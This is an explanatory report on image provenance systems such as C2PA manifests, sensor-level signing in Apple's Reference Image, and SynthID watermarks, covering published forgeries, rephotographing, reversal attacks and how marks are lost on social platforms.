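An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the replacement would normally carry a later date than the original. That could make a photograph of an old flood look recent. To make a picture look older than it is, an attacker would need a dishonest or compromised authority. C2PA offers some protection against this by keeping a separate trust list for time-stamp authorities (C2PA, 2025). Golaszewski and colleagues recommend including evidence of the time in the data the camera signs.

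C2PA's revocation checking is weak partly because its designers chose to protect privacy. The specification permits only one way to check whether a certificate has been revoked, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the validator queries a server about that certificate. The server's operator could learn which pictures people are looking at, so C2PA made the check optional. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that C2PA could instead use revocation lists, which its specification forbids. A validator would download the whole list and search it privately, so nobody would learn which certificate it was checking.

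C2PA's design also lets the camera's software obtain proof, at the time of signing, that its certificate is in good standing. According to C2PA's security guidance, validators can then keep accepting the manifest indefinitely, even if the issuer later revokes the certificate. If a thief steals a camera's key this year, the photographer's pictures from last year should remain valid. But the proof doesn't help when the flaw existed from the start. Nikon's certificates were in good standing when Horshack's camera signed the pug image, so proof from that moment would have supported the forgery.

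A genuine picture can also lose its proof without being attacked, because its credential can expire. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that US law requires people to keep election records for 22 months and some financial records for 25. A credential that lasts only a year would be of little use in a dispute near the end of those periods. A trusted time-stamp is supposed to prevent this, provided that software adds one and validators handle it correctly.

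The five weaknesses affect the comparison differently. Accepting revoked certificates raises *f*, while expiry lowers *a*, the share of authentic files that carry a valid signature. Changing a date or location does neither, but it helps people present a real picture in a false context, which requires no AI. Signed AI marks share most of these problems because they use the same manifests and validators.

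Golaszewski and colleagues' claim that C2PA fails on all five goals needs some qualification. Three of the goals are their own, and C2PA never promised to protect every part of a file. It leaves some parts unprotected so that people can remove sensitive details, such as a location, after signing. Still, people may trust an unprotected location if a validator displays it beside a valid signature. The team proposes extra signatures as a safer way to allow such removals.

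They also criticise the conformance programme for relying largely on companies' own reports, not examining products' code, and setting no security requirements for validators. A camera app's high rating therefore has limited value if the viewer's validator skips an important check.

The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification (January 2026) include some of the team's suggested fixes. Golaszewski and colleagues say, however, that version 2.4 (April) addressed none of their concerns. They call C2PA a promising idea that people should not yet rely on for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

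### AI images signed as Pixel photographs

In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that even the top-rated camera app could be made to sign fakes. He published an AI-generated picture with a valid signature describing it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app. He used a compromised Android phone, and the signing key stayed inside its security chip. He also posted an AI-generated video on YouTube, which labelled it "captured with a camera".

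Buchanan chose the Pixel app because of its Level 2 rating. A forger can make the same kind of choice. Most viewers will accept a valid signature from any well-known make, so the forger needs only one vulnerable device. Suppose that validators trust 20 models, and that at any given time each has a 5% chance of having a flaw that lets its owner sign false data. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one model is vulnerable is

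1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64%

This resembles the problem with AI marks, where a deceiver can choose the one good generator that doesn't add any. With cameras, however, C2PA or a manufacturer can withdraw trust from a vulnerable device, though honest owners of the same device then lose their signatures too.

How long a device stays vulnerable depends on the flaw. Manufacturers can fix software, but Buchanan writes that new flaws are appearing faster than Google can release fixes, partly because of language models. At the time, publicly known flaws allowed anyone to compromise a fully updated Pixel without special equipment. This is early evidence that AI can raise *f* by helping people attack signing devices.

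Updates will eventually fix the publicly known software flaws, but Buchanan is more pessimistic about undisclosed flaws and hardware weaknesses. Governments and phone forensics companies can collect flaws and keep them secret, and they are among the groups with the most to gain from a convincing forgery. Hardware weaknesses remain in phones that people already own. He concludes that C2PA on Android "is broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched".

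That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Buchanan reports that a security update stopped his attack on one cheap Samsung phone, so software can sometimes compensate for weak hardware. Google could also stop issuing certificates to the most vulnerable models. But his result shows that Level 2 didn't prevent a determined person from forging a capture signature. This failure matters most for the disputed pictures that such people produce.

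Buchanan says he told the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. On the day his article appeared, the "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his YouTube video, and he assumes someone at Google removed it by hand. He responded by linking to another forged video. Removing the label from a known fake does not stop the phones from signing more.

Google's privacy protections could make other forgeries from the same phone harder to find. Every picture has its own key, and Google says that even it can't link two pictures from the same phone. If investigators identified one forgery, Google could revoke that picture's certificate, but it would apparently have no way to find the other pictures that phone had signed.

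### Signing at the sensor

One remedy is to make it harder to insert false data between the sensor and the signature. *Signing Right Away*, published in 2025, proposes protecting the connection between the sensor and the processor so that the processor could detect false or repeated data. The device would then process and sign the picture inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system, and produce an ordinary C2PA file. An owner who controlled Android would no longer control the software that prepares the picture, though a flaw in the isolated environment could still allow forgeries.

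Apple's Reference Image goes further by having the sensor itself sign the picture, so the processor never handles unsigned data. Gregory and Apple's engineers describe the main steps:

1. At the factory, each sensor creates its own key and never releases the private half. Apple certifies the public half.
2. When the photographer selects the mode, the camera restarts in a restricted state in which the sensor's own software can't alter the picture.
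3. The sensor signs the raw pixel data as soon as it captures them.
4. The phone's security chip signs a few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting. These can't change the pixels.
5. The phone stores everything as a "digital negative". If the owner later chooses to "develop" it, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers.
6. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone. They then turn the raw data into a viewable picture, and Apple signs it.

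Someone who took control of the phone's operating system could delete a negative or refuse to send it, but couldn't choose the pixels that the sensor signs. Apple says the design should withstand a jailbreak, in which an owner uses a flaw to escape Apple's restrictions. This requirement is realistic, since another new model, the iPhone Duo, was jailbroken on the day it went on sale, according to a headline displayed beside MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*.

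Apple also handles time differently from C2PA. The phone regularly collects a signed token from Apple's time service, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one. If the signed photograph contains a token from time *t*₁, the phone must have taken it after *t*₁. Once the picture exists, the phone requests a second time-stamp at *t*₂, which proves that it was taken before then:

*t*₁ ≤ time of capture ≤ *t*₂

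If a photographer's phone gets a token at 9:50, loses its connection, takes a picture at 10:00, and reconnects at 18:00, the reference image would prove only that the picture was taken between 9:50 and 18:00. This range is less exact than a time from the Pixel's internal clock, but it doesn't depend on a clock inside a device that the owner might control.

Apple's method of revocation avoids the privacy problem that led C2PA to make checks optional. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that devices check pictures against a list they have already downloaded, so they never reveal which picture someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend a very similar method for C2PA. Apple also keeps a private record of which sensor took each photograph. Users have to trust Apple with this record, but it lets Apple revoke all the pictures from one compromised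 sensor, which Google's design appears to rule out. Schneier writes that the system can also verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but Apple's paper contradicts this, at least for outside observers.

### Objections to Apple's design

Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, calls the approach the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph reflects what a camera captured, but also raises unanswered questions.

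The most practical limitation is availability. Only the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max can take reference images. The feature needs a new sensor, so Apple can't add it to older phones through an update. MacRumors reports that Apple did not launch it in China because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, people could develop and view reference images at launch but could not take them. Other apps can display the images through Apple's software tools, according to Apple (2026).

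Critics also object that the system depends entirely on Apple. A reader of Schneier's blog remarks that Apple, rather than a photographer or institution, vouches for a picture after the user uploads it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised a similar concern about anonymity, which depends on Apple's cloud working as promised. Every finished reference image carries the same Apple signature, so a serious flaw in the signing service could cast doubt on all of them, including those from untampered sensors.

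Apple responds, in a passage quoted by Tsai, that experts can examine the software that develops the pictures and verify that it doesn't alter them. Such checks may be difficult in practice. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, studied the same cloud system before Reference Image existed, when Apple was using it for AI features. They note that Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, which would let outsiders compile published source code and confirm that it produces exactly the program on Apple's servers. Without them, experts have to work backwards from the finished program, which takes longer and makes it easier to miss something.

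Another reader of Schneier's blog worries that revocation could be misused to discredit a journalist. An attacker could compromise the journalist's phone, report it as compromised, and hope that Apple would revoke the genuine pictures along with any fakes. Apple can revoke individual photographs, which could limit the damage, but it would need to know which ones were genuine. Acting faster on reports of forgery would make this attack easier.

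Other readers ask why Apple didn't use C2PA, which would work with other companies' products. Apple's engineers reply that C2PA certifies edits from signing onwards, and that a viewer can't detect a failure in that chain. Reference Image avoids the problem by showing an unedited picture to compare with the edited one. But a newsroom that receives pictures from several makes of camera now has to handle two systems.

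### Photographs of screens

The data protection in *Signing Right Away* and Apple's sensor cannot by itself prevent rephotographing, in which a forger displays an AI image on a good screen and photographs it. The sensor accurately records the light from the screen, and the camera produces a valid signature using genuine software and a key that is still secure. The forger needs no technical knowledge. Before Apple announced its system, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over both hardware and software would push forgers towards this kind of attack.

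Rephotographing could affect viewers greatly because it works with every camera that signs. In a hypothetical case, half of disputed files are AI-made, and 30% of those carry a signature because somebody photographed them on a screen. If 90% of authentic files are signed, the chance that a signed file is authentic is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If only 2% of authentic files are signed, the chance falls to about 0.06. Rephotographing is therefore more dangerous while few cameras sign.

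Signed time-stamps make it harder to backdate a rephotographed fake. With Apple's time bounds, a picture taken today can't carry last month's date, so a forger who fakes an explosion from last month has to explain the late date. Time-stamps don't stop someone from faking an event on the day it supposedly happened, which generators now make easy.

Sony tries to detect rephotographing directly. Its Camera Verify system adds depth information to the signed record, so a checker can confirm that the camera was facing a three-dimensional scene rather than a flat screen or print. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes a beta version for still images on several cameras, including the A7 IV, with video support planned for after autumn 2025.

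If such a check caught 95% of rephotographed fakes and wrongly rejected 2% of authentic pictures, the rate of forged signatures in the example would fall from 30% to 1.5%. The chance that a signed picture is authentic would rise from 0.75 to 0.98 with high coverage, and from 0.06 to 0.57 with low coverage. Even a good check would leave a lot of doubt about a signed picture if signatures were rare and many people photographed screens.

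Depth is also harder to judge in some pictures than in others. A simple rule against flat subjects would reject genuine photographs of documents and paintings. Distant scenes may be difficult too. If the camera measures depth by comparing light from two sides of its lens, as many autofocus systems do, the difference is proportional to 1/*Z*, where *Z* is the distance. Between objects 1 and 2 metres away, 1/*Z* changes by 0.5. Between objects 100 and 200 metres away, it changes by only 0.005, a hundred times less. A burning building across a river could therefore look nearly as flat as a screen. A forger might also build a physical model or project a fake onto an uneven surface.

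The company may check for photographed screens, but Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the private AI model that examines raw sensor data does so. Makers of specialist camera apps have run such checks for some time. A general test of sensor data might miss a photographed screen, since the photograph comes from a genuine sensor. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for forgers to adapt, but also prevents outsiders from measuring how many photographed screens the test misses.

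These checks judge the picture's contents, so they can accept fakes and reject genuine photos. A depth check may also become less reliable as displays improve, which could weaken capture signing even though better image generators don't weaken it directly.

### Devices and cloud services

The forgeries support a conclusion that Young and colleagues had reached in February 2026. They found that conventional offline devices can't provide high-confidence provenance, whereas cloud services that sign their own AI output can. Because a cloud company runs the generator, the software that writes the manifest, and the hardware that holds the key, the user can't change the picture before the company signs it. A camera's signing equipment is in the hands of its user, who may want to deceive others.

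On this measure, signed AI marks are more trustworthy than most capture signatures. Suppose only 5% of AI-made disputed files keep a signed AI mark, and one authentic file in 10,000 carries one by mistake or forgery. If half of disputed files are AI-made, a file with the mark has a 0.998 chance of being AI-made. In the earlier example with few signing cameras, a file with a capture signature had only a 0.67 chance of being authentic.

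But this advantage is of limited use, because most people who spread fakes want to remove AI marks, not forge them. Cloud signing also can't stop someone from getting an AI mark on a real photograph by sending it to the service for a trivial change. If people did this to 5% of the disputed files that are authentic, half of the files with an AI mark would be essentially real, even though every signature was accurate.

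Capture signing depends much more on resisting forgery than AI marking does, so a weakness in signing devices harms it more than an equal weakness in cloud signing would harm AI marking. Someone whose genuine picture has its authenticity disputed may still have to rely on an imperfect camera signature, along with the original file, other witnesses and other photographs.

Young and colleagues' finding also predates Reference Image, which combines the two approaches. Apple processes the image and adds the final signature in its cloud, so the only part in the owner's hands that must be trustworthy is a sensor with its own key. This gives an attacker much less to work on than an entire phone. But Apple can check only what the sensor sends, so it has to infer from signed pixels that there was a real scene in front of the lens, whereas an AI company knows where its picture came from because it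 made it.

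## Tests of files that carry more than one mark

Many AI images now carry both a signed manifest and a watermark. OpenAI has added SynthID watermarks to its images alongside C2PA manifests since May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. If a platform strips the manifest, the watermark may survive. But the two marks can also conflict, and a viewer who checks only one may then get the wrong answer.

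### Recovering a lost manifest

The identifier in a watermark can lead to a copy of the manifest stored online. A manifest backed up in this way is a "durable Content Credential". The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how software creates one:

1. It adds a watermark containing a short identifier and an indication of where to find the manifest.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the watermarked file.
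3. It puts the identifier and the fingerprint in the manifest and signs the whole package.
4. It embeds the manifest in the file and stores a copy online.

If the file later turns up without its manifest, a validator reads the identifier from the watermark and fetches the stored copy. It then compares fingerprints and checks the signature.

The fingerprint protects against someone copying the watermark onto a different picture. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the test. If φ_ref is the stored fingerprint and φ_q is the fingerprint of the picture in question, both written as lists of numbers, the validator accepts the manifest when

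‖φ_q − φ_ref‖ ≤ *R*

A larger limit *R* tolerates more editing, but it also lets more wrong pictures through.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* tested both techniques on the same altered copies of pictures. At least one of them linked the copy back to its manifest in 69% of cases. The order of the steps also matters, because adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, ISCC, so much that 62% of the pictures no longer matched the fingerprints computed before watermarking.

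False matches are a more serious problem, because they attach one file's history to another. Across all versions of the TrustMark watermark, detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures. The benchmark's advice is therefore to check for the particular identifier a file should contain. That check helps a publisher find copies of its own photograph, but a viewer who doesn't know where a picture came from has no identifier to check for.

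A fingerprint search is more likely to return a false match as the database grows. If each comparison has an independent chance *p* of a false match, a search through *N* stored files returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in 10 million, this is about 10% for a million files and 63% for 10 million. With the same *p*, the best fingerprinting method in the benchmark recognised 75.5% of altered pictures.

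Recovery could still help capture signing considerably. Suppose cameras sign 90% of authentic disputed files, but platforms strip 80% of the manifests, which leaves *a* at 0.18. Suppose also that half of disputed files are AI-made, and that 5% of those keep an AI mark and 1% carry a forged signature. An unmarked file then has a 0.53 chance of being AI-made. If recovery worked for 69% of the stripped files, *a* would rise to 0.68 and this chance to 0.74.

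AI marking gains less than authentic marking from a watermark that links to a manifest. Viewers can already learn from the watermark that AI was involved, so the recovered manifest mainly adds details, such as which tool someone used. Honest photographers usually want to keep the link, but someone trying to deceive viewers can break it by destroying the watermark.

Some photographers can't safely use the system, however. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that photojournalists worried about privacy may not want to store anything about their pictures on a server. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from several common types of fingerprint, so a stored fingerprint can also reveal what a picture shows. *Soft Redaction* proposes replacing the readable fingerprint with a cryptographic proof that the two fingerprints are close enough.

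### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out what a validator should conclude when some of these checks succeed and others fail. They assumed that a company had made and signed the file in a secure cloud service, added a watermark, stored a fingerprint, and linked both to a copy of the manifest. They listed 60 possible combinations of results after attacks, edits and technical errors. The table groups these combinations by what the validator finds.

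| What the validator finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| The attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored one that does | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads only to a stored manifest that doesn't match | 10 | Low |
| The watermark leads to no record, but the fingerprint matches an entry in the database | 18 | Lowest |
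| Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint leads to a record | 12 | None |

Twenty combinations therefore give high confidence, each in one of two ways. In the first, the attached manifest passes the usual checks, and the validator can stop there. In the second, the validator uses the identifier in the watermark to fetch the stored manifest, then compares that manifest's hash with the file. The second way works even if someone has replaced the original manifest with one from another file.

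High confidence means that the file is exactly the one the company signed and nobody has changed the company's statements about it. A watermark alone can't show this, because it is designed to survive changes. If someone replaced a face in a marked picture, the detector might still read the whole identifier, but the hash would no longer match.

A screenshot or recompressed copy fails the exact-match requirement because its hash is different, so it can get only low confidence at best on Microsoft's scale, however well the watermark survives. Recovering a manifest through a watermark therefore helps mainly when someone has removed the manifest without altering the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's procedure is less strict and accepts a recovered manifest if the fingerprints are similar.

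Young and colleagues recommend that public validators show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from the rest, and that forensic investigators have access to all results. Showing the public only high-confidence results would prevent some false labels but hide useful evidence about many recompressed photographs. A validator could instead show the signed original beside the copy, with a message that they differ. If a forged watermark led to the wrong record, the viewer would probably notice that the pictures showed different things.

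The 60 combinations come from reasoning about possible failures, and Microsoft didn't measure how often each occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no record until more companies adopt C2PA.

### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack makes authentic media look AI-made or AI-made media look authentic. Young and colleagues work through an example of each and compare what viewers would see.

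The first is a trivial AI edit to a real photograph. The attacker could take the agency's photograph of Trump grimacing, have an AI editor erase a spot on the red carpet, and then cite the editor's accurate AI mark as proof that the grimace is fake.

In the second, the attacker makes an AI image, removes its manifest and watermark, and takes a screenshot. The attacker then signs the screenshot with a stolen certificate and adds a statement that a camera captured it.

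| Attack | What a bare label shows | What a detailed display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial AI edit to a real photograph | AI made or modified the picture | A thumbnail of the original, with the edited area marked |
| False camera claim on an AI image | A camera captured the picture | The same false claim and the signer's name, or a warning if someone has reported the theft |

More detail in the manifest helps against the first attack because the manifest is true, so the viewer can see that AI changed the carpet and left the face alone. In the second attack the manifest is false, and extra detail may only make it more convincing. Protection then depends on an up-to-date trust list and on how well the signing device resists misuse. The forged Nikon and Pixel photographs show that devices do not always resist it well enough.

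An attacker can also weaken the defence against the first attack by removing the manifest and recompressing the edited photograph. The watermark may survive, but the stored manifest no longer matches the file exactly. A validator that followed Microsoft's advice would then show the public no result, while a separate watermark detector could still report the photograph as AI.

In another version, the attacker leaves the real photograph untouched and asks an AI system for a very similar picture. A detector correctly identifies that picture as AI-made, and the attacker uses the result to dispute the original. A capture signature with an earlier date would help the photographer respond. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers could one day keep their manifests in a shared database, so that others could find the original record.

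A bare label can mislead even without an attacker. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's SynthID detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said this was wrong, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. Even a correct label would have been hard to interpret, because "made or edited" covers both an invented scene and a retouched photograph.

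Visible labels have a similar weakness. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that they can be forged and may discourage people from looking up the signed record.

### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

Microsoft's manifest route doesn't require the watermark to agree with the manifest. The 60 combinations also omit cases where a valid manifest matches the file but the watermark leads to the record of a different version. This could happen if someone edited an AI image and signed the result as a new file.

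Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested a similar case. They made 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and gave each one a 256-bit PixelSeal watermark to identify it as AI-made. They then signed copies with two different manifests:

- **Honest:** Stable Diffusion XL created the picture, and the digital source type is the output of a trained algorithm.
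- **Misleading:** A program called PhotoEditor edited the picture. The manifest gives no digital source type.

Both signatures were mathematically valid. Nemecek and colleagues say the misleading manifest was also within the rules, because C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture. The manifest contains no explicit claim that a person made the picture, but viewers may assume so.

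The researchers submitted one of the pictures to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker in three forms. With no manifest, the checker found no Content Credential. With the honest manifest, it identified the picture as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it described an edited picture and didn't mention AI, although the watermark was still there. It also warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves.

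Their proposed solution is to check both marks and compare the results.

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | No evidence from either mark | Evidence of AI, but no history |
| **Valid manifest** | The manifest is the only evidence | The marks agree if the manifest discloses AI, and conflict if it doesn't |

The cross-check counted a watermark as present if at least 192 of its 256 bits (75%) were correct. An unmarked picture should match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above chance. The team also compressed the pictures, cropped them or simulated a screenshot before adding the misleading manifest. The worst-affected picture kept 90.2% of its watermark bits. The cross-check classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with conflicting marks.

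This shows that the contradiction is possible and that software can detect it, but the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the cross-check would work in ordinary use. The researchers knew which watermark to look for because they had added it themselves. They also included no real photographs with valid camera manifests, so they didn't measure how often the cross-check would wrongly flag one. With a detector as unreliable as TrustMark's, 59 to 153 of every 1,000 genuine signed photographs would appear to contradict their manifests.

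Nemecek and colleagues say the same contradiction could arise if someone lightly edited a watermarked AI picture in Photoshop and exported it with a Content Credential, though they didn't test this. They suggest that C2PA could require signing software to look for watermarks before it issues a manifest. They describe the gap as technically straightforward to close, but it may be harder than that because the software would need access to many companies' private detectors.

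A deceiver can also defeat the cross-check by removing the watermark before signing. Most camera photographs have no AI watermark, so its absence wouldn't look suspicious, although Nemecek and colleagues argue that the absence can be observed. They acknowledge that once a watermark falls below the detection threshold, the misleading manifest is the only mark left, and the cross-check can't find the problem.

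The cross-check is therefore best at catching carelessness and honest mistakes. For example, a designer might not know that the picture they are editing is AI-generated, because its manifest has already disappeared. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats disagreement between a watermark and a signed history as a reason to investigate, which is more sensible than automatically calling the file fake.

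### Photographs partly altered by AI

A file can be both a camera photograph and an AI product, so conflicting marks don't always mean that someone is being dishonest. Phones now routinely make such files. In February 2025, Google Photos began watermarking pictures edited with Reimagine, one of its generative AI tools. Chawake (2026), in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*, reports that Apple's update does the same for some AI-edited photographs on iPhones. So a holiday photograph with an AI-generated sky could have the same kind of watermark as a scene generated entirely by AI.

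The watermark may also miss the edits that matter most. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that some changes are too small for SynthID to mark, such as a new colour for a small flower in the background. But a small edit can change what a picture proves, as when someone erased two parked vehicles to make it look as if a fire hazard was gone. A large edit, such as replacing much of the sky, may not matter at all.

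With an edit history built from the manifests of the camera and later programs, nobody has to call the whole picture authentic or synthetic. Google says that Google Photos shows the capture and the AI edits as separate entries, such as "Media captured with a camera" and "Edited with AI tools". It also shows which company signed the information, with the most recent signer first. An insurer with a photograph of a dented car could then ask whether AI had changed the dent or only the background.

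Nemecek and colleagues' proposed cross-check would need adjusting for such files. In their tests, a manifest counted as disclosing AI only if its digital source type was the output of a trained algorithm. A manifest that correctly recorded a camera photograph and listed an AI edit separately might not meet this criterion. The software would have to check the whole history before reporting a conflict between the marks.

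Without a file's history, a viewer may get only a confusing verdict. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini about a doctored photograph of a crying woman that the White House had posted. Gemini's first answer was that the image showed signs of manipulation with Google's AI. Its next answer was that the image was authentic, and in a third test its answer was that Google's AI had not made it. Viewers would have learned much more from the original photograph and a record of the edit than from any of these answers.

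Edit histories can be incomplete. Young and colleagues point out that someone can copy AI-made pixels from one picture and paste them into another, so that the new picture's history doesn't mention AI. A watermark that survived in the pasted area might show this. WAM, a method Google compared with SynthID, can separate marked regions from unmarked ones and recover different messages from small areas. But each AI tool that edits a picture may add another watermark, and Young and colleagues warn that too many watermarks increase detection errors.

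The history also depends on every program that handles the file. If someone crops the picture even once in an app that doesn't support C2PA, the validator can no longer verify it, even if the camera and every earlier editor produced accurate records.

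## Field measurements of coverage and of marks lost online

Most people see a disputed picture on a social network or in a messaging app, after at least one company has copied and recompressed it. Whether they learn anything from a mark depends on three shares: the share of files marked when they are made, the share of those that still have the mark when they reach the platform, and the share of those that the platform labels. Companies mostly publish counts of marked files instead. Even a very large count doesn't establish coverage, because nobody knows how many files there are in total.

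### How many files start with an AI mark

Google publishes the largest count. By October 2026 it had put its SynthID watermark into more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to company figures in Constantin's *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports earlier Google totals of more than 10 billion items in May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later. If these totals are roughly right, Google marked about 80 billion images and videos between mid-May and early October 2026, or about 570 million a day.

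The total doesn't measure what share of AI media has the watermark. SynthID would be in 72% of AI images and videos if the world's generators made 250 billion over the same period, but in 18% if they made a trillion. The count probably also includes many drafts that users never posted, and real photographs edited with Google's AI.

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, after more than a year of tests with journalists and researchers. Anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or sound file to check whether it contains the watermark. The site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists Apple as coming soon. Until Apple is added, the detector may find no watermark in an AI-edited iPhone photograph even if Apple's software added one.

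Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the site describes itself as "not a general AI detector". It can find no watermark in an AI-made file because the company whose AI made it doesn't use SynthID, because the file is older than the company's adoption of SynthID, or because heavy editing has weakened the signal. The site also limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks. These restrictions slow attackers who want to practise removing the watermark, but they may also stop a newsroom from screening everything readers send in.

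Few people check for marks. According to Constantin, Google receives more than a million requests a day to check files through Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, or about one for every 570 files it newly marks. Viewers also have to guess which company's detector to try. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for public detectors from 13 companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

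In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested ten popular AI tools from several companies on 21 September 2026. They asked each tool for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street, though some could make only one of the two. They then examined the 17 resulting files with four public checking tools.

| Best machine-readable marks found | Tools |
|---|---|
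| Signed manifest and SynthID | Gemini, OpenAI (image), Runway (image) |
| Signed manifest only | Adobe Firefly, CapCut, Grok, OpenAI (video) |
| Unsigned metadata only | Meta AI, HappyHorse, Kling |
| None, only a visible logo | Luma |

Nine of the ten tools therefore added some machine-readable mark. In the early 2025 audit of 50 image generators, only 38% did. That audit included many small apps, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but marking seems to have spread among large services. Since the September test, Kling and Meta's Muse agent have begun attaching manifests.

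Seven of the ten tools, including Meta AI, Grok and Firefly, made files without SynthID. Some of these tools may use watermarks that the four checking tools can't read. Meta, for example, runs its own checker for pictures from its Muse Image models. The researchers used each tool as an online service, so their results don't cover people who run an open-weight model themselves and can leave the mark out.

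Visible marks may become rarer even as invisible ones spread. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content, but the invisible one stays, according to Bonk's *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (2026).

### Which cameras and phones sign

Capture signatures have no count comparable to Google's 180 billion. What exists is a list of devices that can sign, on very different terms.

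| Terms | Devices |
|---|---|
| Signs every photograph by default | Google Pixel 10 |
| The photographer has to select a special mode | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max |
| The photographer has to buy a licence | Supported Sony cameras |
| The maker offers signing on certain models | Several Leica cameras, Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, some Vivo phones |
| The maker suspended signing after a security flaw | Nikon Z6 III |

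In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to attach manifests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Pixel 10 was the first phone to attach them to every photo, and Times of AI reports that Google plans to attach them to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

Sony's terms show how much effort signing can still require. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page, a licence costs $24.99 a year and, as of December 2026, covers still pictures but not video. To show clients or followers that a picture is signed, a photographer can issue a Camera Verify report with its own web address. After the first month, the free plan includes one report credit a month, and 30 credits cost $7.99 a month. Signing plus 30 credits a month costs about $121 a year. A news agency can easily afford that, but a bystander who photographs a crime is unlikely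 to have bought a licence beforehand.

No dedicated camera had passed C2PA's conformance programme by mid-2026. A validator that relies on C2PA's current trust list may therefore report a genuine Leica or Canon signature as valid but not trusted.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of new or circulating photographs that carry a capture signature, so the 2% in the earlier probability examples is an assumption. The real share is very likely small, because signing by default is limited to recent phones. If such phones made up 1% of those in use and their owners took an average number of pictures, about 1% of new phone photographs would be signed by default. The share among all circulating pictures would be even lower, because most of them are older or come from other devices.

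### How manifests disappear without anyone meaning to remove them

When someone posts a picture with a manifest stored beside it, a social network typically does three things:

1. It decodes the file into plain pixels.
2. It resizes the picture for different screens.
3. It compresses each version again and writes it to a new file.

The new file contains a manifest only if the software is programmed to copy it. Many services discard metadata on purpose, since it takes up space and can reveal where a user lives. Copying the manifest wouldn't be enough, because resizing changes the picture's hash, so the platform would have to sign a new manifest, as a C2PA editing program does.

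Messaging apps often compress pictures to save data, which removes the manifest. A sender can sometimes avoid this by attaching the original file as a document. Screenshots lose the manifest too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that most upload paths strip manifests.

Preserving manifests online requires changes at many companies, including those that store and deliver pictures for other websites. Some of these, such as Cloudflare, now offer to keep manifests. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes updating the web for manifests as slow and expensive. A watermark doesn't need these changes because it is embedded in the pixels.

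Google's laboratory tests of SynthID suggest that a good watermark can survive screenshots, resizing and ordinary recompression. Heavy compression makes detection less accurate, however, so Google asks people to submit the best available copy to its detector. Cropping, which people often do for innocent reasons, can also defeat weaker systems. Constantin cites a Reuters test from July 2026 in which Meta's checker missed cropped versions of Meta's own AI pictures.

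Repeated sharing makes the difference between manifests and watermarks much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of AI-made files start with a manifest, 50% start with a watermark, and each repost preserves 10% of manifests and 90% of watermarks. After three reposts, 0.08% of the files (0.8 × 0.1³) would still have a manifest and 36% (0.5 × 0.9³) would still have a watermark. A viral picture may be reposted far more than three times.

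### What platforms keep and label

Platforms have promised for years to read marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found nine that say they detect AI content through signatures or metadata attached when it was generated: Behance, DeviantArt, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Several groups have tested what happens in practice.

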